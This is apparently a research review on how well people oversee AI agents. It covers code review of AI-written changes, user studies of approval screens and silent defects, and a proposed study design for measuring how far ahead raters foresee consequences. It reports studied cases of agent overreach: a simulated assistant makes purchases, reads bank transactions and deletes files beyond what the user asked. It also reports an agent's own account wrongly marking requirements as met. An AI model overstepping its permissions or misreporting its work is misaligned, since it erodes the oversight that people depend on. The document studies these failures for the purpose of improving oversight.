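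Automated tests often run at the same stage as review, so their effect can also be mistaken for the reviewers'. In Gerrit, the review tool behind the data on Qt, VTK and ITK, tests can check every proposed change and post their results beside the reviewers' comments. Suppose the shop's unreviewed changes skip the tests as well. Of the 30 first-week defects per 1,000, the tests alone might remove 15 and the reviewers another 5, leaving the 10 in the table. The reviewers would then have prevented 5 of the 15 defects that reached them, or 33%, rather than 67%. If the tests catch hardly any late defects, the reviewers' share of those stays at about 20%. The drop from 33% to 20% would be much smaller than the one in the table. Separating the reviewers' effect from that of the tests requires a group of changes that were tested but not reviewed by a human.

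A reviewer's approval isn't a probability, so it can't produce a Brier score, but Gerrit also records how confident the reviewer was. Reviewers score a change as positive or negative and give their confidence as 1 or 2. A researcher could compare how often changes with hesitant and confident approvals led to defects after a week, a month and six months. If confident approvals were safer at a week but not at six months, that would suggest a horizon somewhere between the two. McIntosh and colleagues looked at how many changes reviewers had discussed or rushed, but not at these scores.

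### Reviewing code that AI writes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of changes labelled as AI-written there rose from almost none to about 90%. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026 they had done so, and the number of pull requests per reviewer had also doubled.

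| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests approved without a comment stayed at about half. Yet the merge rate fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell a little.

If human review had been preventing many early defects, reverts would probably have risen when there was less of it. Perhaps reviewers hadn't been preventing many defects that show up quickly, or perhaps the AI reviewers took over that work. The changes people stopped reviewing may also have been mainly the safe ones. The company's records aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and He and colleagues claim only that they found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality.

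The revert figure is also a weak measure of later trouble. It is the share of a month's pull requests that undo an earlier change, and it doesn't track which change they undo or when someone approved it. When output is growing, it understates late failures. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes in January and reverts 20 of them in April, when it handles 2,000 a month. The team reverted 2% of January's changes, but April's revert rate is 1%. He and colleagues mention this dilution. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times the earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times.

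He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within seven days, developers opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-written change than after other changes. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they may have just been busier. The estimated remaining difference was 0.3 points after seven days and 0.6 after fourteen, neither distinguishable from zero.

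This test could easily miss real damage. About 45% of changes had such a fix within a week anyway, and many of those fixes must have been unrelated to the change before them. A repair counted only if the same author made it in the same repository, so an accounting team's repair of the nameless invoices wouldn't have counted. He and colleagues call their measures "short-horizon proxies" that miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

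Other studies of AI-written code mostly describe how people review it, and their findings on speed conflict. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The agents in the first study may have had easier tasks, which is its suggested explanation for why changes by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged especially fast. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most changes that people made with AI help closed without any explicit review, and those from people with little ownership of the code went through faster than those from core members. Bacchelli and Bird's survey suggests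 that changes from people with little ownership should instead get the slower review, since people who don't know the code well are less likely to notice what a change will break.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared how often people reviewed code changes with and without traces of AI in 224 organizations. They reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI, and reviewed AI-written changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific submitters may account for most of it.

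At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes written by AI rose most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026. So most of the AI-written changes were probably less than six months old when the study ended, too recent to show how many defects would surface in the following months.

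## User studies of people approving AI agents' actions

In user studies, researchers can score each approval immediately because they prepare the agent's actions in advance and know which ones are wrong. Researchers who use code review records instead have to wait months for defects to appear. Participants in user studies also do something close to a rater's real job, since they read what an agent proposes to do, or has just done, and accept or reject it.

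The drawback of planting a fault in advance is that it is usually already there when the person decides. A task tests foresight if the right answer would still depend on later events, such as whether anyone at the shop will want the old name column in three months, even for a person with unlimited time and access to every file and log. If that person could always find the right answer, the task tests detection. Nearly all the tasks in the following studies test detection, and none involves predicting consequences at increasing delays. The studies therefore can't measure how far ahead people can foresee consequences, but they do show how approval depends on what the screen displays, how complex the agent's work is and how confident the rater feels.

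### Stating the consequence on the screen

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens, one of which was designed around consequences. That screen contained the same facts as the full log, but it put the user's original restriction at the top and showed what the request and the earlier steps would do together, with links to the supporting log entries. It didn't label the result a violation, so volunteers still had to compare the result with the restriction.

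Each screen had 20 volunteers, who judged 12 requests apiece, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
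| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The gap between approval rates for harmless and unsafe actions grew from 37 percentage points with the short description to 62 with the stated consequence, so volunteers who saw more information weren't simply rejecting more of everything.

Most of the improvement, 22.5 of the 30.8 points, came from giving people more facts. The effect of stating the consequence is much less certain. Volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the statement and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

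The stated consequences were immediate effects, such as a file reaching someone who shouldn't have it, and the log contained everything needed to work them out. So if the statement helped, it helped people combine facts that were already in the log. Such a statement could warn a rater about the nightly program, but not about code that nobody has written yet.

Raters might also trust wrong or incomplete statements. Hossain and colleagues showed people only correct statements, and they recommend testing whether people notice errors or omissions.

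### Long histories and faults nobody thinks of

In this experiment's 12-step workflows, volunteers approved 20 of 60 unsafe requests with the log and 13 of 60 with the stated consequence. Subtracting these from the totals gives 19 of 60 and 16 of 60 for the shorter workflows. Hossain and colleagues point out that a long history is the hardest kind to piece together from a log, but people with the log did about as badly in short workflows as in long ones. The statement prevented seven approvals in the long workflows and three in the short ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

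These 12 steps also come before the decision, so they measure how far back a volunteer had to read rather than a foresight horizon, which concerns the steps after the decision. A rater could be good at understanding earlier steps and bad at foreseeing later ones, or the reverse.

When a violation involved a dependency across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with the statement and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress such a chain too much, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With the log, people approved a smaller share of these requests (23%) than of the other unsafe ones (36%), so there is no sign that these were unusually hard. Even if the statement had helped here as much as it did overall, it would have prevented only about two approvals.

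Faults can also be hard to find in very simple work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the stated requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%).

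The success rate varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that was supposed to merge overlapping classes but also merged back-to-back ones. Both programs had a single function, so the number of interacting parts is unlikely to explain the gap. More people probably thought of testing a refund than of testing back-to-back classes. A study that compares simple and complex actions would therefore need several different faults at each level of complexity, because one unusually obvious fault could otherwise decide the result.

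Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where people's checking went wrong.

| Stage | Silent defects that reached it |
|---|---|
| All cases | 71 |
| Participant did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The result exposed the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognized the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28. The largest drop was from cases where they did some extra checking to cases where they checked the right kind of thing. In 23 cases, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they had the evidence but didn't recognize what it meant.

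Detection and foresight both require thinking of what might go wrong. A programmer has to think of a refund before testing one, and a rater has to think of the month-end report before predicting that it will fail. But the programmer can then run the test and see the wrong total, while the rater has to wait for the report. The same people would probably have done even worse with faults that depended on later events, though this experiment can't show it.

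People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. The time for a caught defect includes fixing it, so the difference doesn't prove that longer checking finds more defects.

### Confidence in wrong approvals

Participants who missed a silent defect were usually confident that the program met every requirement, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it (4.30 against 4.12 in the first half of the session, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). Their confidence did not become measurably better calibrated after they saw their results between the two halves.

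Their confidence was also a poor guide to which tasks were difficult. It averaged 4.08 for the timetable program, which only one person in 12 got right. Confidence did not reflect ability very well either. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but Dissanayake and colleagues report that less experienced people were not correspondingly less confident. The percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

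Asking raters about their effort may be more informative than asking about their confidence. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, on the same five-point scale, for the one they caught. Some of this difference may come from hindsight, since people who find a defect have good reason to believe they checked carefully. It would still be easy to ask raters whether they checked a request more or less carefully than usual.

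In Hossain and colleagues' study, the Brier score for volunteers' confidence improved from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the stated consequence. This may not mean that volunteers knew more about which of their answers were wrong, because a Brier score also improves when people are right more often. If everyone in a group had stated the group's overall accuracy, $p$, as their confidence every time, the score would be $p(1-p)$.

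| Screen | Decisions correct | Score from always stating the group's accuracy | Volunteers' score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 68.3% | 0.217 | 0.210 | 0.03 |
| Stated consequence | 80.8% | 0.155 | 0.143 | 0.08 |

Volunteers who saw the consequence made better decisions, but their confidence still did little to separate the good decisions from the bad ones.

A better display can make raters' confidence less useful. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested displays for an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. In their final experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They saw the usual record of the agent's steps and screenshots for four answers and a redesigned display for the other four. The redesigned display also listed the task's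 requirements, marked each as met, unmet or unknown, and listed the agent's assumptions.

When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the redesigned display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%. But the published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from their accepting two more correct answers with the redesigned one. Participants' average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows:

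| Decision | Ordinary record | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

People using the ordinary record were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one. The redesigned display removed that difference. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that its column of green check marks may have contributed. The researchers based the marks on the agent's own account, so a requirement could have a check mark because the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

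With only 12 people, the improvements in speed and accuracy could both be due to chance. The evidence for higher confidence in wrong answers is a little stronger, though the lower end of its 95% interval is barely above zero. If that effect is real, a check mark beside "nightly programs tested" could also make a rater more confident in predictions about the next three months, even though the test covered only tonight. A study could test this by asking raters for a separate probability at each delay, with and without the check mark.

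### Deciding before the agent acts

People look further ahead when they set a standing rule, because they have to decide about actions the agent hasn't yet proposed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared such rules with ordinary approval in a preregistered experiment. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and other errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach. These included buying an airport lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions.

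One group approved or denied every action. In another group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Group | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the assistant asked |
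|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 60% | 40% |
| AI model decided which actions to pass on | 54% | 46% |
| Set standing rules | 40% | 67% |

The people who set rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (95% interval 8 to 32). The difference from the group with the AI model was less certain. Yan recruited some of the rule-setters late and without random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

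The rules did little because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still received requests to approve most of the overreach. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 at the time, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Selection partly explains the high approval rate for requests, because people who chose "never" had already blocked some actions they would have denied. But it can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of all overreach went ahead in this group, against 40% in the group asked to approve every action.

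Choosing "ask" can be sensible for someone who doesn't know what the assistant will propose, but it only postpones the decision. If the shop's owners adopt a rule that the agent must ask before it deletes a column, the safety of the old names depends entirely on the judgment of whoever answers the request. Feeling in control is not a good measure of protection either, since participants in all three groups reported high control.

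An action can overreach without doing harm. Everyone in the rule-setting group who received a request to phone the airport about the flight approved it, and many travellers would be glad of the call. The action most relevant to foresight was permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Of the 34 people who had to decide on every action, 12 allowed the deletion, as did 17 of the 29 rule-setters who received the request. Whether allowing it was a mistake depends on whether anybody needs the timesheet later, just as the harm from losing the old name column depends on whether anybody needs that column. The assistant's day was fictional and the session lasted about 11 minutes, so the study had no later outcomes to compare with people's decisions.

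People's earlier views did not reliably predict even their own decisions. Before the simulated day began, participants said how the assistant should handle some example actions. Participants in the rule-setting group later received 56 requests to approve overreach that they had said the assistant should never carry out, and they approved 24 of them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a similar change in standards in an earlier study with 12 participants. One participant asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of six, and decided that this was probably good enough. If the shop asked its raters after three months whether a change had gone well, some might likewise have lowered their standards.

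### How developers reduce what they have to foresee

Experienced users of coding agents seem to do much of their looking ahead before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' company. The developers wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and worked out plans with it. They also split large tasks into small pieces that had few side effects and that they could test separately.

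Working in small pieces leaves less to foresee, because the developer can check each piece before allowing the next. The developers may work this way because they have learned not to rely on foreseeing distant consequences, so their habits aren't evidence that they can.

Once an agent was running, the developers rarely watched it. Afterwards, Dhanorkar and colleagues found, many relied on shortcuts.

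- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The interviews don't measure how often these shortcuts fail, but the experiments show that some of them can. Every silent defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks passed its checks. In another study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. They recognized 39% of wrong answers when a flowchart summarized the process, and 65% when a list set out the requirements and assumptions, but the two displays came with different questions, so the size of that gap means little. The beginners' low success rate suggests that trusting an agent in unfamiliar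 areas is also risky. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he had shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing all the lines and finding that they "looked legit".

Plans and tests are weakest for late consequences, because they cover only what somebody thought of at the time.

The developers were more careful when more depended on the code. One read and approved every line of code in a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. A study that uses throwaway code might therefore underestimate how far ahead raters can foresee consequences when they are protecting a real customer database. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed the developers in July and August 2025, when the developers were giving agents fairly small tasks. The researchers think the small tasks may explain why so few developers watched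 the agents at work, and they call for research on longer and more complex tasks.

### Attention after a run of successes

Raters' attention may also depend on what the agent did last. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure (40%) than on those that came before one (39%). The researchers treat the result as suggestive, but if it holds up, a single success may be enough to make people stop looking closely.

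Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people become complacent. This is a serious problem for applying the experiments to real work, where someone approving an ordinary agent's actions may go for days without seeing a bad one. By contrast, a third of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* contained a silent defect and another third a visible one, and half of the requests that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers judged were unsafe.

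Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests at the shop are unsafe, and a rater approves unsafe and harmless requests at the rates the volunteers did for each. If the screen states the consequence, the rater will stop about 8 unsafe requests and reject about 140 harmless ones. If it gives only a short description, the rater will stop 4 or 5 and reject about 80. Either way, the rater needlessly rejects roughly 18 requests for every unsafe one stopped. Few shops would tolerate this for long, and a rater under pressure to approve more requests would probably approve more unsafe ones too. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main danger when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how common violations are.

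## How to measure a rater's horizon by predicting first and observing later

Nobody appears to have published a predict-then-observe study of people who approve AI agents' actions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses a similar method, scoring written predictions of an action's effect against what then happened. But the predictions came from AI agents in simulated text worlds and covered only the next observation.

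Two experiments did part of what such a study would need. In one, programmers predicted how long their own work would take. In the other, shoppers rated a chatbot before and after learning how their purchases had turned out.

### Programmers who forecast their own working times

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) tested how AI tools affected 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They did the tasks and reported how long each had taken.

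On average, the programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, but it lengthened them by 19%. Someone who had predicted no effect would have been wrong by 19 percentage points, while the programmers were wrong by 43. Experts did even worse. Economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

Yet the programmers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with actual completion times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. They could foresee roughly how long a task would take, but not what difference AI would make. A rater may likewise know which weeks are risky without knowing whether a schema change adds to the risk. Becker and colleagues could detect the problem only because they asked for forecasts both with and without AI and had a comparison group.

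After the study, the programmers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. So researchers can't learn what an action led to by asking raters how they think it went.

The trial doesn't measure a horizon. Its tasks took two hours on average, so it tested in effect only one short delay. The forecasts were single numbers rather than probabilities, and the programmers were predicting their own work, which they could speed up or slow down.

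The 19% figure also describes AI tools from early 2025 and is probably out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that began in August 2025. METR (2026) now estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for ten programmers from the original trial and by 4% for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason.

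METR has since tried a design that avoids this problem. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone did the same task with AI and was randomly assigned one of two models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

METR has also collected more self-reports, with reservations. In its early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent said AI made their work twice as valuable and expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027. METR would like to survey the same people again, but even if their later estimates matched the forecast, both could be too high. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic staff put their speed-up at as much as 12 times in informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence in its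 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Shoppers who rated a chatbot twice

Unlike the programmers, the shoppers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues judged the same thing before and after they knew the outcome. Their ratings of one chatbot fell sharply. Buyers also decided whether to keep the product. The regret rate was 64% among buyers advised by the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 23% among those advised by the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes.

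A rating out of 5 can't turn out right or wrong, so it has no Brier score. Participants who bought nothing got no further information, so they couldn't discover that they had turned down a good product. The 200 participants saw only ten shopping scenarios, a small sample of the advice a chatbot might give.

A study of raters could copy one feature of Liang and colleagues' training method. The model that simulates outcomes doesn't need access to the chatbot's conversation with the customer, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by describing a product more attractively. A test of an agent's action should likewise run the action and ignore the agent's explanation of it.

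### The protocol

For the online shop, a full predict-then-observe study would go as follows.

1. Record every action the agent proposes over several weeks, and draw a random sample from each combination of domain (such as database or website) and complexity.
2. Save each approval screen, every file the rater could have opened, and a copy of the shop's software at that moment.
3. Before any rater sees an action, write down the outcomes, the delays, the baseline, the margin, and the test that decides whether each outcome has happened.
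4. Ask raters for the probability of each outcome in each period, once if the action goes ahead and once if it doesn't. Then ask whether they would approve it.
5. Run the action on one copy of the software, leave another copy alone, and feed both the same orders.
6. Score the predictions at each delay against the baseline.
7. Estimate how the raters' advantage changes with delay, allowing for differences between raters and between actions.

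The researchers should choose the actions, because METR's second experiment shows what can happen when participants choose. The researchers can include extra complex actions if they weight the results afterwards. If the agent proposes 9,000 simple actions and 1,000 complex ones, and the study uses 500 of each, every simple action should count 18 times and every complex one twice.

The raters should be people who would do the job. Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media, which is reasonable for comparing approval screens but wouldn't show how far ahead the shop's own engineers can foresee consequences.

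The researchers should save any script that a command runs, as well as the command itself, and record whether the rater opened the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, points out that approval prompts show commands rather than their effects. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Without these records, the researchers can't tell whether a bad prediction came from poor foresight or from not having seen what the action was.

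The choice of delays depends on how people will use the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues, who studied 86 deployed systems and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before intervention. Delays of one, three and ten steps would cover such systems while they run, but the shop also needs delays of a day, a month and three months for what happens after the agent stops. For each fault, the study should record when it happened and when somebody noticed it, since the two can be weeks apart.

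Raters should probably type their probabilities instead of using a slider. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, by DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, randomly varied how people entered their forecasts. Most variations made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when a slider covered a wider range.

Payment can encourage honest answers if it follows the Brier score. Suppose a rater who believes the true chance of a fault is $p$ states $x$, and earns \$5 × (1 − squared error). Their expected payment is

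$$5\left[1 - p(1-x)^2 - (1-p)x^2\right]$$

The expected payment is highest at $x = p$, so raters expect to earn the most by stating the probability they believe. Becker and colleagues paid experts by a similar rule but set a minimum payment of zero, and they acknowledge that honest answers were therefore not always optimal. The rule here needs no such minimum because the squared error of a probability can't exceed 1. The incentive is weak, however. A rater who believes the risk is 10% but states 0% expects to earn \$4.50 instead of \$4.55.

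Asking for so many probabilities may make raters more careful than they normally are. To check, the researchers could randomly assign some raters to approve or reject actions without giving probabilities. If those raters approve harmful actions more often, the measured horizon is probably longer than raters' horizon in everyday approvals.

### Scoring the effect and fitting the decline

The two copies let an evaluator score a rater's prediction of an action's effect. Suppose the rater puts the chance of a new fault in the first week at 30% with the schema change and 5% without it, which is a predicted effect of 25 percentage points. The shop runs 50 pairs of copies, each pair with a different stream of orders. Faults appear in 14 of the changed copies and 4 of the unchanged ones, an effect of 20 points. The rater's squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025. If similar changes have raised the risk by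 6 points on average, the baseline predicts 6 points and its squared error is 0.14² = 0.0196. A single pair of copies would give a noisier result, but on average the noise adds the same amount to both errors.

To estimate the decline, let $D_{ijk}$ be the baseline's squared error minus the squared error of rater $i$ on action $j$ at delay $d_k$. A simple model is

$$D_{ijk} = \mu_k + u_i + w_i \ln d_k + v_{jk} + e_{ijk}$$

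Here $\mu_k$ is the average advantage at that delay, $u_i$ is how much better or worse than average the rater is, and $w_i$ is how much faster or slower the rater's advantage fades. The term $v_{jk}$ is how predictable the action was at that delay, and $e_{ijk}$ is everything else. A rater's horizon is the last delay before $\mu_k + u_i + w_i \ln d_k$ falls below the margin. Each delay has its own $\mu_k$, so the average result doesn't depend on the shape of a fitted curve, unlike the PredictionBook estimates, which depended heavily on it.

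Without $v_{jk}$, a rater who judged mostly certificate renewals would look more far-sighted than one who judged schema changes. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) explains that average accuracy is a fair measure of skill only if everybody answers the same questions or the analysis allows for how hard the questions are. In their forecasting tournament, models that allowed for difficulty and timing identified skilled forecasters better than simpler measures.

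Asking about every delay for the same action prevents the selection effect that made distant events look easy to predict on forecasting websites. It also reduces the number of actions needed to compare delays. For example, if raters' advantages at a day and at a month have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, using different actions for each delay would require four times as many actions in total for an equally precise comparison.

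The disadvantage is that a rater who sees five delays in a row may choose one number and adjust it slightly for each, as Tetlock's forecasters seemed to do. Giving some raters only one delay per action would show whether seeing all five changes the answers.

### Rejected actions and unfinished outcomes

In a sandbox, the shop can run every action, including those the rater rejected. But some outcomes appear only in the live system, where rejecting an action normally means nobody learns what would have happened. Yan asked participants at the end whether they were happy with what the assistant had done, but listed only the actions that had gone ahead, so their answers couldn't show whether they had blocked anything useful.

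The shop can estimate how many rejected actions would have caused a fault by carrying out a random sample of those that a separate safety check has found to be low-risk and reversible. Suppose raters reject 100 actions, the shop carries out 20 of them at random, and 6 cause a fault. Each of the 20 represents five rejected actions, so the shop estimates that 30 of the 100 would have caused a fault. With such a small sample, the true number could be anywhere from about 15 to 50. The estimate doesn't apply to actions the safety check rules out, which may be the most dangerous ones.

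The late outcomes of recent actions also aren't known yet. Suppose 300 of 600 actions have completed their third month, and 60 of those 300 caused a new fault in the last period, a rate of 20%. Counting the other 300 as free of faults would reduce the rate to 10% and reward raters who had underestimated late risks. Adding only the recent actions that have already caused a fault would make the rate too high. The simplest fair rule is to score each delay using only actions that began at least that long ago.

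Repairs can also hide late outcomes. If someone reverses the schema change on the first day, it can't cause any names to be lost in the third month. If the researchers left out every repaired change, the late results would cover only the changes that had gone that long without repair, which are probably safer than the rest. The researchers could keep one sandbox copy unrepaired and apply a standard repair to another. The unrepaired copy would show what the action could eventually do, and the repaired one would be closer to what the shop would experience.

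### Keeping raters away from the results

A rater who expects the invoices to fail might warn the accountants, who could then prevent the failure. The rater would get a bad score despite having foreseen the problem correctly. A rater who earns more if a predicted fault occurs also has a reason to cause it. The researchers should therefore keep the predictions secret, run the test where raters have no access, and check outcomes automatically where possible. Anyone who has to judge whether an outcome counts as a fault shouldn't know what the raters predicted or which copy received the change.

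Those precautions would be hard to maintain in a live system for three months, and that is a long time to wait for results. The researchers can instead use finished cases, such as schema changes from two years ago. They can rebuild the approval screens from the shop's records and ask people who weren't there to predict what happened next. Bernard used the same idea when he asked for forecasts of trials whose long-run results weren't yet public.

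Finished cases have no copy without the change for comparison unless the shop can still run the old software, and they leave out most of the changes raters rejected. Raters may have heard about a famous failure, and an AI assistant may have learned about it in training. The old agent may also have made different mistakes from the current one. It would make sense to use finished cases mainly for long delays and new sandbox runs for short ones, with both covering the one-week delay. If raters' skill at one week differed greatly between the two, the researchers would have little reason to trust finished cases for one-year delays.

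### How many actions a study needs

Raters' advantage over the baseline varies a lot from one action to the next. Suppose the baseline forecast is 20% and a rater says 60%. The rater's squared error is 0.48 lower than the baseline's if a fault occurs and 0.32 higher if none does. The study has to estimate a small average from these large positive and negative differences.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of these paired differences and $\delta$ the average difference the study should be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent items is

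$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.25}{0.02}\right)^2 = 35^2 = 1{,}225$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Without the 0.84, the study would be as likely to miss the difference as to find it. The standard deviation of 0.25 is an assumption that a small pilot should check, because the answer depends heavily on it.

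| Difference in Brier score | Items needed if the standard deviation is 0.15 | Items needed if it is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 | 196 |
| 0.02 | 441 | 1,225 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 | 4,900 |

If 20% of actions cause a fault, the baseline's Brier score is 0.16, and an advantage of 0.02 is a skill of 0.125. The calculation that gave 1,225 items is for showing that raters have any skill. If the researchers want to show that raters' skill exceeds a margin of 0.1, or 0.016 in Brier score, the same 1,225 items are enough only if the true advantage is 0.036, which is 0.02 above the margin.

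Testing delays in order and stopping at the first failure reduces the chance of reaching the later ones. If raters' true advantage were 0.02 at each of three delays, and each test independently had an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance of passing all three would be 0.8³, or 51%. The study would therefore report too short a horizon about half the time.

The 1,225 items also have to be independent, and predictions by the same person aren't. A rater who is always too optimistic makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly, so a 25th prediction adds less information than a prediction by somebody new. If each rater makes $m$ predictions and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of

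$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If each rater makes 25 predictions and the correlation is only 0.05, the factor is 2.2, so the study would need about 2,700 predictions from 108 raters instead of 1,225 from 49.

Related actions cause the same problem, usually to a greater degree. If ten raters judge one schema change and it unexpectedly fails, all ten get a bad score together. Ten changes to the same table may also fail for a single reason. With $R$ raters, $A$ actions and $N$ predictions in a balanced design, the variance of the average is approximately

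$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho_R}{R} + \frac{\rho_A}{A} + \frac{1-\rho_R-\rho_A}{N}\right)$$

where $\rho_R$ is the correlation between predictions by the same rater and $\rho_A$ the correlation between predictions about the same action. The study needs the part in parentheses to be at most 1/1,225.

If $\rho_R$ is 0.05 and $\rho_A$ is 0.4, then 150 raters who each judge 17 actions, with 1,500 different actions in total, would be just enough. They would make 2,550 predictions at each delay. The same number of predictions from 30 raters and 255 actions would be equivalent to only about 290 independent items. At five minutes per action, the 150-rater design would take each rater about an hour and a half.

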